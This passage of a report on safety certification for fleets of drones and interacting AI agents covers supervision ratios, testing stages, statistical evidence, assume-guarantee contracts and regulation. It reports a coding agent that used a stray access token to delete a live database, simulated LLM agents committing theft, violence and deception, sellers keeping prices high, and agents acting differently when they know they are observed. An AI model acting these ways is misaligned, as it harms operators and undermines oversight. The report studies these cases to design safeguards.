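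Experiments can test far fewer aircraft per pilot than companies would like to use. One NASA simulation tested 16 pilots with one, three and five aircraft, so it cannot establish that 20 would be safe. Even if no pilot made a serious mistake with five, considerable doubt would remain about that number. If one pilot in six were prone to such a mistake, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 16 would make one.

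Extrapolating from small fleets is risky because emergencies overlap much more often as a fleet grows. Suppose each drone has an urgent problem once every ten hours, and the supervisor needs three minutes to resolve it. With five drones, a second problem begins before the first is resolved about once every 100 hours. With 20 drones, this happens about once every five and a half hours, which is 18 times as often even though the fleet is only four times as large. Urgent problems would still occupy the supervisor only 10% of the time, so a regulator who looked only at average workload would see plenty of spare capacity.

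Problems with a shared cause would be worse, as they were for the purchasing fleet's supervisors. If a storm affected all 20 drones at once, the supervisor would need an hour to deal with them, longer than many drones can stay in the air. With a ratio this high, the drones must be able to reach their fallback state, such as landing at a safe site, without waiting for a person.

The proposed American rules rely on much of this automation. According to Sloane, a flight coordinator could tell a drone to change height, change direction or return to base, but could not fly it by hand. These simple commands make it easier to oversee many drones. Crenshaw objects that police and fire crews need to manoeuvre a drone in real time to see what is happening at an incident. His objection is reasonable, but a person steering a camera around a burning building cannot also watch 19 other drones, so the number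 of drones each person supervises has to depend on the task as well as the aircraft.

### Two operators in the same airspace

Suppose a cap allows each company 100 drones, and two delivery companies each fly 100 over the same city. Both comply, but the city has 200 drones overhead, as many as if one company had flown twice its limit. There would be about four times as many encounters as with one company's 100, because the number of pairs of drones rises from 4,950 to 19,900. Of those pairs, 10,000 contain one drone from each company, so about half of the possible conflicts would remain even if each company kept its own drones perfectly separated. With ten such companies, about 90% would remain.

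The cap per operator also does not depend on area, so it does not limit density even when there is only one operator. A hundred drones may be sparse across a whole state, but in a district of 25 square kilometres they would be nearly four times the 26 that the earlier calculation allowed.

The limit makes more sense as a threshold for closer scrutiny of how a company manages safety. A faulty software update can ground or crash every drone in a fleet, so one bad decision can do more damage at a company with 200 drones than at a company with 100. Counting drones by operator is reasonable for this purpose, though it misses faults that two companies share because they bought the same aircraft.

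The FAA's main answer to crowding is shared flight planning. It would certify automated data service providers under a companion rule, Part 146, to help keep drones apart. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025) explains that an operator could hire a provider or act as its own, but the services would have to exchange data with one another. Without that exchange, two operators could unknowingly send drones to the same place.

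*Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, a NASA paper, describes the plans that operators share as blocks of airspace defined by latitude, longitude, height and time. Before take-off, the service compares the new plan with the others in the system. According to Woolpert, it then adjusts the height, route or departure time to remove any conflict. During the flight, it compares the drone's position with the plan and alerts other airspace users if the drone strays.

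Shared planning makes the capacity of the airspace the effective limit. If every delivery from a shopping centre uses one corridor, and each flight reserves it for two minutes, no more than 30 flights an hour can use it, whether they belong to one company or ten. Shared planning is a good solution to the problem of two operators for drones that take part and follow their plans.

A drone traffic service does not help where nobody has to use it. The FAA's concept of operations would require measures to keep drones apart in controlled airspace and over certain populated areas. Aloft, which makes drone traffic software, objects that the population map would impose traffic services on a town of fewer than 100 people. Aloft would require them only in controlled airspace. Its objection seems fair, but its proposal would let two delivery companies fly over the same busy suburb without traffic services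 if the suburb were outside controlled airspace. It would be better to base the requirement on how many flights operators expect in an area.

Another gap is that some crewed aircraft would not broadcast their position, and the proposal would sometimes require these aircraft to give way to drones. Ryan notes that the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

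Plans that fit together in normal conditions can also fail in an emergency. Suppose each of the two companies has 100 drones and lists the same ten emergency landing sites. Each site can take one drone a minute, and every drone keeps enough battery for 15 minutes. Either fleet alone can land in ten minutes, so each company's emergency plan passes inspection. If a storm forces both fleets down together, the 200 drones need 20 minutes, and 50 of them run out of battery before a site is free. Checking the original routes for conflicts would not reveal this problem.

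An authority therefore needs to limit the number of drones in an area as well as keep flights separated. In this example the limit is 150 drones in the air at once across all operators, because ten sites can take 150 landings in 15 minutes. The FAA would have some of the information it needs to set such a limit, since each operator would have to report the boundaries of its area and its approximate number of daily flights. But the FAA's fact sheet does not mention a limit on the combined total, and daily counts would be too coarse a measure, because 1,000 flights spread over a day create far fewer conflicts than 1,000 at dinner time.

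Keeping drones apart does not limit the total risk to people below or the total noise. The services can also become a common cause of failure if both companies use the same provider. An area's rules need to cover an outage at that provider, for instance by stopping new departures while drones already in the air complete a landing plan stored on board.

Woolpert reports live tests of these services with the FAA in North Texas from 2023, and NASA has simulated several operators using them together. UK CAA (2026), published in July, describes how today's largely procedural system would have to become digital and automated to handle large numbers of simultaneous flights. It supports the idea that shared services are necessary, but as a programme for future work it cannot show that they will keep working when several large fleets have an emergency at the same time.

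### What carries over to software agents

The parts market has the same weakness as the city's airspace. A cap of 100 agents per company does not limit the total if a fourth or fifth company joins. The closest equivalent to reserving a block of air is reserving money in the market's shared ledger before an agent places an order.

The open web has no authority that could require such reservations. A traffic service can compare a drone's position with its plan, but the market has no way to track what an agent buys elsewhere. A drone frees its airspace within minutes, while a purchasing agent's order may tie up money for months, so total exposure will grow if the market releases the reservation too soon.

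Supervision ratios carry over even less well. A flight coordinator can choose from a few standard commands, but someone supervising a purchasing agent may have to read a contract before deciding whether to cancel it. A ratio of 20 drones per person is therefore a poor guide to how many purchasing agents one person can oversee. The calculation of overlapping emergencies does carry over, provided the operator measures how often its own agents need urgent help and how long each case takes.

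## Testing the whole fleet before approval

An assessor has to check that the actual fleet is safe within its limits, whether those limits come from a formula or from another industry's rules. Tests with few agents need few resources and do little damage when they go wrong, so the assessor can start with each agent alone, then test pairs, representative mixtures, the full fleet in simulation and finally a small live fleet. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar progression, with an investigation before going on whenever a stage's results disagree with those of the previous stage.

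### One agent, then two

Testing an agent alone finds the faults that don't depend on other agents. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank. In a trial, it handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting names dropped the Vietnamese accents. Running 300 agents to find a fault like this would be wasteful.

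Even for one agent, passing its tests is limited evidence, because the tests may not cover every requirement. Tuan and Sanyal generate test cases automatically from the regulations that apply to the agent, including at least one case where the agent should apply a rule and one where it should catch a violation. In their pilot study, these cases covered 48% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33% for cases built around invented customers.

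Testing agents in pairs can show that two agents read the same order differently, or that one can leak information the other is allowed to see. The 300 purchasing agents form 44,850 pairs, but many of these pairs are duplicates. If the three companies use six designs between them, only 21 pairings need testing, including each design with itself.

Testing agents in pairs cannot reveal failures that require a majority, a long chain of agents or a crowd. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the biases of interacting language models change in both strength and form as the group grows, and that comparing one agent with a group does not explain the changes. Group size also mattered in the pricing experiments with DeepSeek-R1, where three sellers kept prices further above the competitive level than two did.

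### Mixing models from different vendors

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, for 15 days. In four of the towns, every agent used the same model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini. Everything else was the same at the start, including the agents' roles, resources and rules.

The town had more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, and live weather and news. Agents kept memories and diaries, paid credits to restore their energy, and died if it ran out. They could change the town's rules by a 70% vote. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software did not prevent any of them.

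The study's eleven measures covered survival, crime, voting, the places and tools agents used, public writing, relationships, the economy, additions to the constitution, breaches committed through speech, and the creation of new tools. The table shows the results that matter most for safety. The violation rate is the percentage of actions that were violence, theft or arson.

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violation rate in its own town | Violation rate in the mixed town | Confirmed deceptions in its own town |
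|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, and added 32 articles to their constitution. The Grok agents all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but never voted, and they also died out. In the mixed town, three of the ten agents survived, and the ten committed 237 violations as a group.

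Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the population around it, so a model that passes its tests in isolation may behave unsafely among other vendors' models. Their example is the Claude agents, which committed no violations in their own town but did commit some in the mixed one. However, there were only three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two Claude agents. The study also did not test any agent alone, so "in isolation" here means among nine copies of the same model.

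The largest change was in the opposite direction, with Grok's violation rate about ten times lower in the mixed town than in the all-Grok town. The study attributes this to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. That is plausible, but the all-Grok town lasted only a few days, so the two rates cover very different periods.

The study's own figures cast doubt on its further claim that violation rates depend on the model rather than the role. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third committed three. All three ran on the same model, so their roles, or chance, must have mattered too.

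Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same broad outcomes, but the numbers varied, and the reported results come from one run of each. They used cheaper models rather than each vendor's best and started every run with the same number of agents. The instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to regain influence, while noting that violence was criminal, and told the "conflict mediator" to manufacture conflict. For these reasons, the violation rates can't be used to predict how often purchasing agents would misbehave. The experiment is still a good reason to test agents in the mixture in which they will run, as Akkil and colleagues recommend for certification.

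Test results also depend on what the testers count. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, mostly by agents that falsely claimed to have no credits when begging for some. Automated detection was also unreliable. A language model flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but the town's records confirmed only 12. Some of the others were true reports of thefts.

A representative mixture should sometimes include a few hostile or stubborn agents. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali (2026) had groups of language models decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts, and added a minority that always argued for one answer. Alerts that a lone agent judged almost identically could lead to very different group decisions. A group's behaviour before the minority was added predicted how it would respond, including in groups of 24 and 48. If that holds for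 other tasks, testers could use a trial without hostile agents to choose which attacks to run.

### The full fleet in simulation

Tests on a small group of agents may understate the risk in a larger one. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, the agents' tendency to follow the majority stayed about the same or strengthened, while their own leaning towards one option tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore probably at least as easy to lead astray as the groups of 50 in the main experiments.

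Testers should try several fleet sizes below the maximum as well as the maximum itself, because an envelope that permits up to 300 agents also permits 120. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an exploratory study of simulated races to develop AI, found that behaviour did not change steadily in one direction as the number of agents rose from three to five.

The simulation also has to preserve the ratio of agents to resources. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), four agents shared a resource with room for two. Larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin flip would have overloaded it 31.25% of the time, because three or more of the four try at once in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes. Differences in the personalities assigned to the agents may explain part of the gap between larger and smaller models. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents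 can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that whether more sophisticated agents help or harm depends on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents, so a fleet that uses a better model still needs to be tested.

Shared information can also make agents act alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents received correct evidence that capacity had increased but still left some of it unused. Their choices stayed aligned when every agent received the same addition. The additions that helped were ones that differed from agent to agent. If the purchasing agents will all read one price feed, a simulation that gives each agent slightly different prices could miss the rush to buy that it is meant to detect.

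### What simulation leaves out

Simulations usually give agents fewer tools, tidier inputs and less time to adapt to one another than they will have in use. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that adding detail does not necessarily solve this. A complicated simulation may look realistic in general and still be hard to match to a particular market.

It suggests multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less trustworthy simulation. If a run has no failures, the factor has to apply to the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out, because any multiple of zero is zero. There is no agreed way to choose the factor.

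When several companies' agents interact, no company can build the whole simulation alone, because each lacks the others' agents. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. A company can invent a range of plausible counterparties or use copies of its own agent, but the result depends on its guesses. Reid and colleagues prefer a shared test environment, with rules requiring every participant to join. The operator of the parts market could require this before admitting a company. Nobody can require it on the open web, so companies there have to rely on invented counterparties.

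Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Reid and colleagues describe a check in which testers tell an agent either that it is being evaluated, that it is in real use, or that it is unmonitored, and keep everything else the same. If its behaviour changes, good results in simulation deserve less trust.

### A small live fleet

A pilot exposes the agents to real messages, delays and counterparties, but it can look safer than the full fleet because it is small. If 30 purchasing agents are spread at random over 3,000 parts, an average of 0.15 pairs will bid on the same part, compared with 15 pairs in the full fleet. Restricting the pilot to 300 parts would give each agent about as much competition as in the full fleet, but total spending would still be lower.

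Pilots also tend to get more human attention than the full fleet will, which can hide coordination problems. If all five supervisors watched the 30 agents, each would oversee six instead of the planned average of 60. A better pilot would have one supervisor spend half their working time on those 30 agents. A separate safety team could also watch, intervening only to prevent serious harm and recording each intervention.

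The operator can then expand in steps, for example to 75, 150 and 300 agents, and compare the results at each step with the simulation's prediction. If 75 agents produce twice the predicted number of disputed orders, the operator has little reason to trust the prediction for 300.

### How much evidence a claim needs

Suppose a fleet completes N independent trials without failing. If its true chance of failure per trial is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

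(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

If a fleet completes 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3%. If the true rate were higher than that, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be lower, but the test cannot rule out rates up to about 3%.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Running 300 agents for 100 hours gives 30,000 agent-hours, and one failure in 10,000 agent-hours is then a fair bound for faults that strike agents independently. But the same run gives only 100 hours of all the agents operating together, so the bound for failures of the whole fleet is about 3 in 100 hours, however many agents are added.

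The earlier example of a shared model shows how misleading agent-hours can be. Each agent made a serious error about once in 100 hours, and the 180 agents on one model all erred together about once in 1,000 hours. A 100-hour test of the fleet would record roughly 270 independent errors, which is plenty of data on individual agents, but it would have a 90% chance of recording no shared failure of that model.

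Stronger claims quickly become expensive:

| Claim about whole-fleet failures, with 95% confidence | Clean fleet-hours needed | Time with one fleet | Time with 100 simulated fleets in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3 in 100 hours | 100 | About 4 days | 1 hour |
| At most 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 30 hours |
| At most 1 a year | 26,280 | 3 years | 11 days |

The last column assumes that the simulation is accurate and that the failure rate stays constant over time. A hundred one-hour runs could not reveal a collapse that takes four days to develop, as the Grok town's did. Trials also have to be independent, and hours within one run rarely are, because agents remember earlier events. If a flaw tends to affect either all of a ten-hour run or none of it, 100 hours in ten runs are closer to ten trials than to 100. The bound is then about 26%. (The 3/N shortcut, which is less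 accurate for small N, gives 30%.) Similarly, 15 days in one of the towns is 360 fleet-hours but may be only one trial.

A single failure raises the bound from about 3/N to 4.7/N. If the developer then fixes the fault, the count should start again because the earlier failure-free hours came from a different fleet. Even rewording an agent's instructions can change how the group behaves.

### Proof by assumptions and guarantees

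Testing alone is too expensive to support a claim of one failure in a million hours. Engineers can sometimes prove such a claim by writing a contract for each part of the system, stating what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees while that assumption holds. If each part's guarantee satisfies the next part's assumption, the contracts together give a guarantee for the whole system.

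Suppose the parts market admits at most 300 agents, and software outside the agents' control limits each one to one order per second. The admitted agents can therefore send at most 300 orders a second. The market's server is guaranteed to answer within two seconds if it receives no more than 300 orders a second. Every order therefore gets an answer within two seconds, and nobody has to test every combination of agents to establish this. The result still depends on the assumption that no agent can reach the server without registering.

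The reasoning can fail when the assumptions are circular. Suppose each agent sends one order a second only while the market's server answers within two seconds, and otherwise keeps resending the order. The agents' guarantee now depends on the server's, and vice versa. Quick answers and few orders satisfy both contracts, but so do slow answers and many repeated orders, because neither side guarantees anything once its assumption is false.

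Engineers can repair this by proving that the system starts in the good condition and that, if each side has behaved well up to any moment, the other will behave well in the next. The fleet then cannot enter the flood by itself, but a ten-second network fault could still push it there, and nothing in the contracts would bring it back. Enforcing a limit on repeats from outside the agents removes the circular dependence.

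Interactions that the contracts do not cover are harder to deal with. If the order limit does not cover requests for quotes, 300 agents could each send 20 requests a second, keep to their contracts and still overwhelm the server. A safety proof that left out these requests would be worthless, as would a proof for OpenAI's test agents that assumed they could not communicate. A proof is therefore reliable only to the extent that the map of links it uses is complete.

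### Contracts that hold with a probability

Language models are too unpredictable for most guarantees to hold every time, so *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* gives each contract a probability. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's policies. The second checks whether current conditions permit the plan, and blocks one room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movement and force.

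For illustration, the paper assumes that the layers succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. In the worst case, their failures never coincide, so the failure rates add up to 23% and the robot is safe 77% of the time. The later layers do better if the early layers remove plans that would have caused trouble later. Assuming the later layers' success rates rise to 0.94 and 0.96, the robot is safe about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96).

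Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. It adds the chances that two layers fail together to the worst-case figure, and the paper presents the result, 0.83, as a lower bound on safety. The paper's exact calculation from the same inputs gives 0.826, and a lower bound cannot be higher than the exact value. The formula gives an upper bound because it counts as safe the occasions when all three layers fail, so an assessor should not base an approval on it.

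The worst-case formula is valid but becomes useless for a large fleet. If each of 300 agents keeps its contract with a probability of 0.99 in a given hour, the failure probabilities add up to 300%, so the formula guarantees nothing. To be 99% sure that all 300 keep their contracts, each would need a probability of about 0.99997. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating that takes about 90,000 failure-free trials of each agent. Even then, the contracts would have to cover the interactions between agents.

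The paper covers only single agents and describes the extension to multiple agents as the most important unfinished work. It suggests adding another layer that traces every instruction from another agent back to a verified person. It also says that its bounds are targets rather than certificates that anyone could use today, partly because each step in an agent's run depends on earlier ones and because a shared model can make several layers fail at once. For now, the method is more useful for deciding who must provide which evidence than for calculating a fleet's safety.

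### Searching for the worst cases

Testers can find rare failures more efficiently by creating unusual conditions than by repeating ordinary ones. If a fleet fails only when a price alert coincides with a slow server, which happens once in 5,000 hours, testers can create that coincidence on the first day.

Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults where agents connect to one another and to their tools. Testers can remove an agent, delay its replies, corrupt its output or make two tools return contradictory answers. They then record whether the fleet contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. For the purchasing fleet, testers could give all 180 agents on one model the same false price and measure how much they commit before something stops them.

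A computer can extend this search by varying a scenario's timing, prices or faults, keeping the versions that bring the fleet closest to a limit, and varying those again. It should also vary the wording of the agents' instructions.

Assessors need random trials under expected conditions to estimate how often the fleet fails, and a deliberate search to learn how badly it can fail. The search cannot give a failure rate because its attacks are not chosen according to how often they occur. If 10 of 50 hand-picked attacks succeed, that does not mean the fleet will fail 20% of the time, and if none succeed, the 3/N rule still does not apply.

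### Testing at the edge and just beyond it

When a rule contains a number, Tuan and Sanyal add test cases just above and just below it. Fleet tests need to do the same for every limit in the envelope, and also for combinations of limits. A fleet may be safe when it reaches any one limit while staying well within the others, yet fail when it reaches several at once.

The purchasing fleet's envelope has 15 lines. Setting each to either a normal value or its limit gives 32,768 combinations, but a well-chosen set of seven tests can include every combination of settings for every pair of lines. That set could miss a failure that needs three lines at their limits, so it makes sense to also test all 15 at their limits, if the fleet can reach that state.

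Tests beyond the edge of the envelope should run in simulation. They show whether harm increases gradually or suddenly, and therefore whether the margin is wide enough. The earlier calculation allowed 15 contacts per agent and predicted that errors could spread without bound at 20. Testers could simulate 16, 18, 20 and 22 contacts. If errors already spread through most of the fleet at 16, the calculation was wrong and the limit of 15 is too close to the point where errors spread widely.

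They should also break each assumption in turn, for instance by letting the market's record of total exposure go out of date, and check that the required response happens. All 300 agents may have to enter their fallback state at once, which can cause another overload if each one messages its supervisor.

Finally, testers should bring conditions back inside the envelope and see whether the fleet recovers. In Magistrali's experiment, average group behaviour returned towards its original level once the hostile agents left, even after 30 rounds of pressure. The purchasing agents that keep resending orders might not recover, because their repeated orders would keep the server slow long after the original fault had gone.

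## Issuing, sharing and renewing the certificate

People who depend on a tested fleet, such as the suppliers who fill its orders, usually can't repeat the tests. A certificate lets them rely on the issuer's judgement, so it needs enough detail to show what that judgement covers and when it stops applying.

### The contents of a fleet certificate

Besides a claim about the group, its envelope and the evidence, a fleet certificate needs to state who is responsible for each limit, which events void the certificate, and when it expires. It names those responsible because a limit on the number of agents per model, for example, has no effect if nobody has to count them. The expiry date guards against changes that nobody notices or reports.

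With the limits already calculated, a short certificate for the purchasing fleet might look like this:

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Claim | The fleet's unrecoverable commitments on the parts market total at most 1 million euros in any hour. |
| Assumptions | The market checks every order against its shared ledger before accepting it. No agent can order without registering. Supervisors can stop all agents on one model within an hour. |
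| Limits | 300 active agents; 100 agents on any one model; 15 counterparties per agent; 60 agents per supervisor within each company; 300 orders a second across the fleet. |
| Evidence | A proof that the ledger cannot accept an order that breaks the limit; 3,000 simulated hours of the full fleet without a breach; tests that give every agent on one model the same false price; a live pilot. |
| Responsible parties | The market for the ledger, registration and order rate; each company for its models, permissions and supervisors; the assessor for the tests. |
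| Void if | A company changes a model or tool without approval, another company joins without approval, or anyone gave false evidence. |
| Expiry | Six months after issue. |

A real certificate would also need numbers for the rest of the envelope, such as how many agents may bid on one part.

The claim depends mainly on the ledger, because 3,000 simulated hours without a breach are still consistent with a rate of about one breach per 1,000 hours, or nearly nine a year. The evidence should also include the length of each run, because failures that come from interaction often need time to emerge and spread, as Reid and colleagues point out.

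The fleet as first described fails because 180 of its agents share a model, and the limit is 100. One company also has a single supervisor for 100 agents, more than the 60 allowed.

The ledger would refuse everything after the first million euros, but the limit on shared models still protects the market if the ledger miscounts. With 100 agents on a model, a shared fault would then cost 1 million euros instead of 1.8 million. The draft sets this limit as a number of agents rather than a percentage because the loss depends on how many err together.

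An issuer who wanted protection against inputs 50% worse than estimated would lower the limits to 66 agents per model, 10 counterparties and 40 agents per supervisor. The full fleet would then need at least five models and three supervisors at each company.

Leaving the envelope briefly should not void the certificate. If the ledger stops responding for ten minutes, the agents enter their fallback state, and the certificate applies again once the ledger recovers. An unapproved change of model should void it, because the evidence then describes a different fleet.

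### Sharing the certificate

The claim, limits, responsible parties and expiry date should be public. Details of successful attacks should stay confidential, like the exact warning levels.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certificates for individual agents, stored with each agent's metadata so that other agents and developers can read them. The same method could work for a fleet, but a stored copy may remain after the approval ends. The issuer therefore also needs a public list of valid certificates, and the market's software should check it whenever an agent registers. The approval covers only this fleet on this market, so it no longer applies to an agent that moves to another market.

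### Who could issue it

A model's developer knows the model best but can't see how customers use it. The legal analysis *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone combines a model with particular tools and deploys it in a particular setting.

Each operator knows its own agents but not its rivals'. If each of the three manufacturers runs 60 agents on the same model, each could truthfully certify that it is within the limit of 100, although the fleet has 180.

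The platform where the agents meet can count orders and refuse them, so it has to enforce many of the limits. But a platform that earns fees on orders has a reason to admit more agents, and it may not know which models they use.

An independent assessor can collect confidential information from all three manufacturers and add it up without showing any manufacturer's information to the others. But it cannot force them to cooperate, and if it depends on their fees, it has a reason to pass them.

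A public authority can compel cooperation. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, national authorities enforcing the EU's AI Act can demand full access to documentation, inspect premises unannounced and, under certain conditions, obtain source code. Expertise is harder to get. The EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units that also had many other duties. It paid senior technical staff the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000, while METR offered $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles.

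The best issuer depends on the governance tier. Under singular governance, the operator has all the records and can stop every agent, but it should not be the only judge of its own fleet because it can be wrong about it. OpenAI, for example, had agents that it wrongly assumed were isolated. An independent assessor should issue the certificate after reviewing the operator's records and running its own tests for hidden links between agents.

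Under federated governance, the parts market can enforce the limits on orders, each manufacturer can sign for its own models and supervisors, and an independent assessor can certify the whole. The market's rules should make disclosure to the assessor a condition of entry. If a failure could seriously harm people outside the market, a public authority should also approve the certificate, because the members might otherwise agree on limits that suit only themselves.

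In open environments, nobody can certify the whole fleet because nobody knows how many operators there are. An operator can prove that its own agents commit at most 1 million euros an hour, but ten such operators could commit 10 million. Each operator's certificate should therefore cover only its own agents. A website or payment service can certify limits on the traffic it carries.

Reid and colleagues identify coordination gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, and this appears to be one of them. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that the AI Act already requires. That could reveal which models many operators share, but it would not enable the AI Office to limit the agents' combined activity.

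### Changes that should reopen approval

A certificate describes the fleet that the assessor tested, so the companies need approval before making a change that could affect the result:

| Change | What it could affect | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The chance of errors and of passing them on, for every agent on that model | Tests of single agents, pairs and the full fleet; the limit on counterparties |
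| New operator | Total numbers, agents per model and each company's share of the budget | The map of links; full-fleet tests with the newcomer's agents |
| More agents | Competition for parts, server load and supervisors' workload | Tests at the new size; the supervision calculation |
| New tool or permission | The agents' contacts and possible losses outside the market | The map of links; attempts to break out of the restrictions |

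A new operator can put the others in breach even if they have changed nothing. If a fourth manufacturer adds 100 agents that use the same model as 100 existing agents, the number of agents using that model doubles. The market should therefore keep the new operator out until the assessor has approved the larger fleet. The existing certificate should remain valid in the meantime.

Model updates are harder to control because the supplier may make them. The manufacturers need contracts that either fix the version or give them enough notice to test the next one. They should also switch a few agents at a time, since updating all 100 at once would spread any new fault to all of them.

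Repeating every test after every small change would be expensive, so it is sensible to speed up renewal for minor updates, as Feng and colleagues propose. But small changes add up. Five successive increases of 10% enlarge a fleet by 61% and multiply its pairs of agents by about 2.6. The assessor should therefore compare each updated fleet with the last fully tested one, not with the previous version.

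European law faces a similar problem with "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines how this applies to agents whose behaviour drifts during use, and concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its provider can't trace that drift. A fleet certificate can use the same idea by listing the changes that the assessor has already tested. Any other change would need approval, as would any measured change in behaviour that nobody can explain.

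An agent can also gain a new power without anyone deciding to grant it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, the agent had a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. A check of the agent's official tools could have missed the token, so renewal should include a search for credentials within the agents' reach.

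### Approval in stages

A regulator can approve a small fleet first and allow it to grow as evidence accumulates. California's robotaxi permits are an example. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

In June 2022, the commission let the robotaxi company Cruise charge for driverless rides in up to 30 cars, on some San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 miles per hour. These conditions limited the fleet as well as each car. In August 2023, the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at any hour across the city, with no cap on the number of cars. About a week later, the DMV had Cruise halve its active fleet after a series of incidents. Smaller, scheduled increases would have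 given the regulators a chance to act before the fleet grew.

The test mileage that the DMV now requires for deployment is also weak evidence about a large fleet. If testing covers 50,000 miles without a certain kind of failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one every 16,700 miles. For 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day, that would allow up to 12 failures a day. Ten cars could complete the test miles without showing what happens when 1,000 cars request help at the same time, so the safety case would have to cover that separately.

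According to the law firm Wiggin, the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four regulators, has suggested releasing software agents' capabilities gradually too, so that they can be monitored in real time. For a fleet, the number of agents also needs to increase gradually.

Doubling the purchasing fleet would quadruple the number of pairs of agents, so smaller steps are safer. Growing the fleet by about 41% at a time would only double the pairs at each step, and could take it from 75 agents to 106, 150, 212 and then 300.

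Before each increase in fleet size, the companies should show that the current fleet has stayed within its envelope for an agreed time and behaved as the simulation predicted. They should also show that all its agents can enter the fallback state at the same time without causing a new overload. For the larger fleet, they need a successful simulation and enough spare capacity in every shared resource, including supervisors.

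The assessor must also recalculate every limit at the next size. If the fleet kept its original mix of models and an even split between companies, 150 agents would pass, with 90 on the shared model and 50 under the third company's only supervisor. At 212 agents, those figures would rise to about 127 and 71, both over their limits. The companies would have to add models and hire a supervisor before expanding to that size, even if the smaller fleet had run perfectly.

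Collecting 3,000 clean live hours before each of the four increases would take 500 days, which few companies would accept. But a stage of 100 hours would probably miss a shared fault in a model. The market should therefore enforce the spending limit from the first day and not relax it because of early success.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act, the UK regulators' statements and the main American measures on AI agents do not require a certificate for a fleet of interacting software agents.

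The AI Act regulates individual models and systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems, but the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses like education or justice. EU lawmakers have delayed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Nannini and colleagues note that even then, providers will do their own assessments of most systems for the listed uses.

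These duties probably wouldn't apply to the purchasing agents, because buying machine parts is not listed as a high-risk use. Nannini and colleagues class an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also judges creditworthiness. A general-purpose agent might still count, because draft guidelines from May 2026 treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service.

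The Act requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its "interaction with natural persons or other systems". This protects each system from the others, but it doesn't limit what they do together. A fleet of purchasing agents could overspend even if every agent coped well with slow servers and garbled messages.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer. Developers of the most capable models can follow it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the Act, and it includes coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the risks they should consider. But a developer still cannot know how many of its customers' agents will meet in one market. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act falls short where agents interact, because managing the risk requires information about the whole ecosystem that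 no single party can obtain. The Act can therefore address some causes of harm from interaction, but it makes nobody responsible for the total harm.

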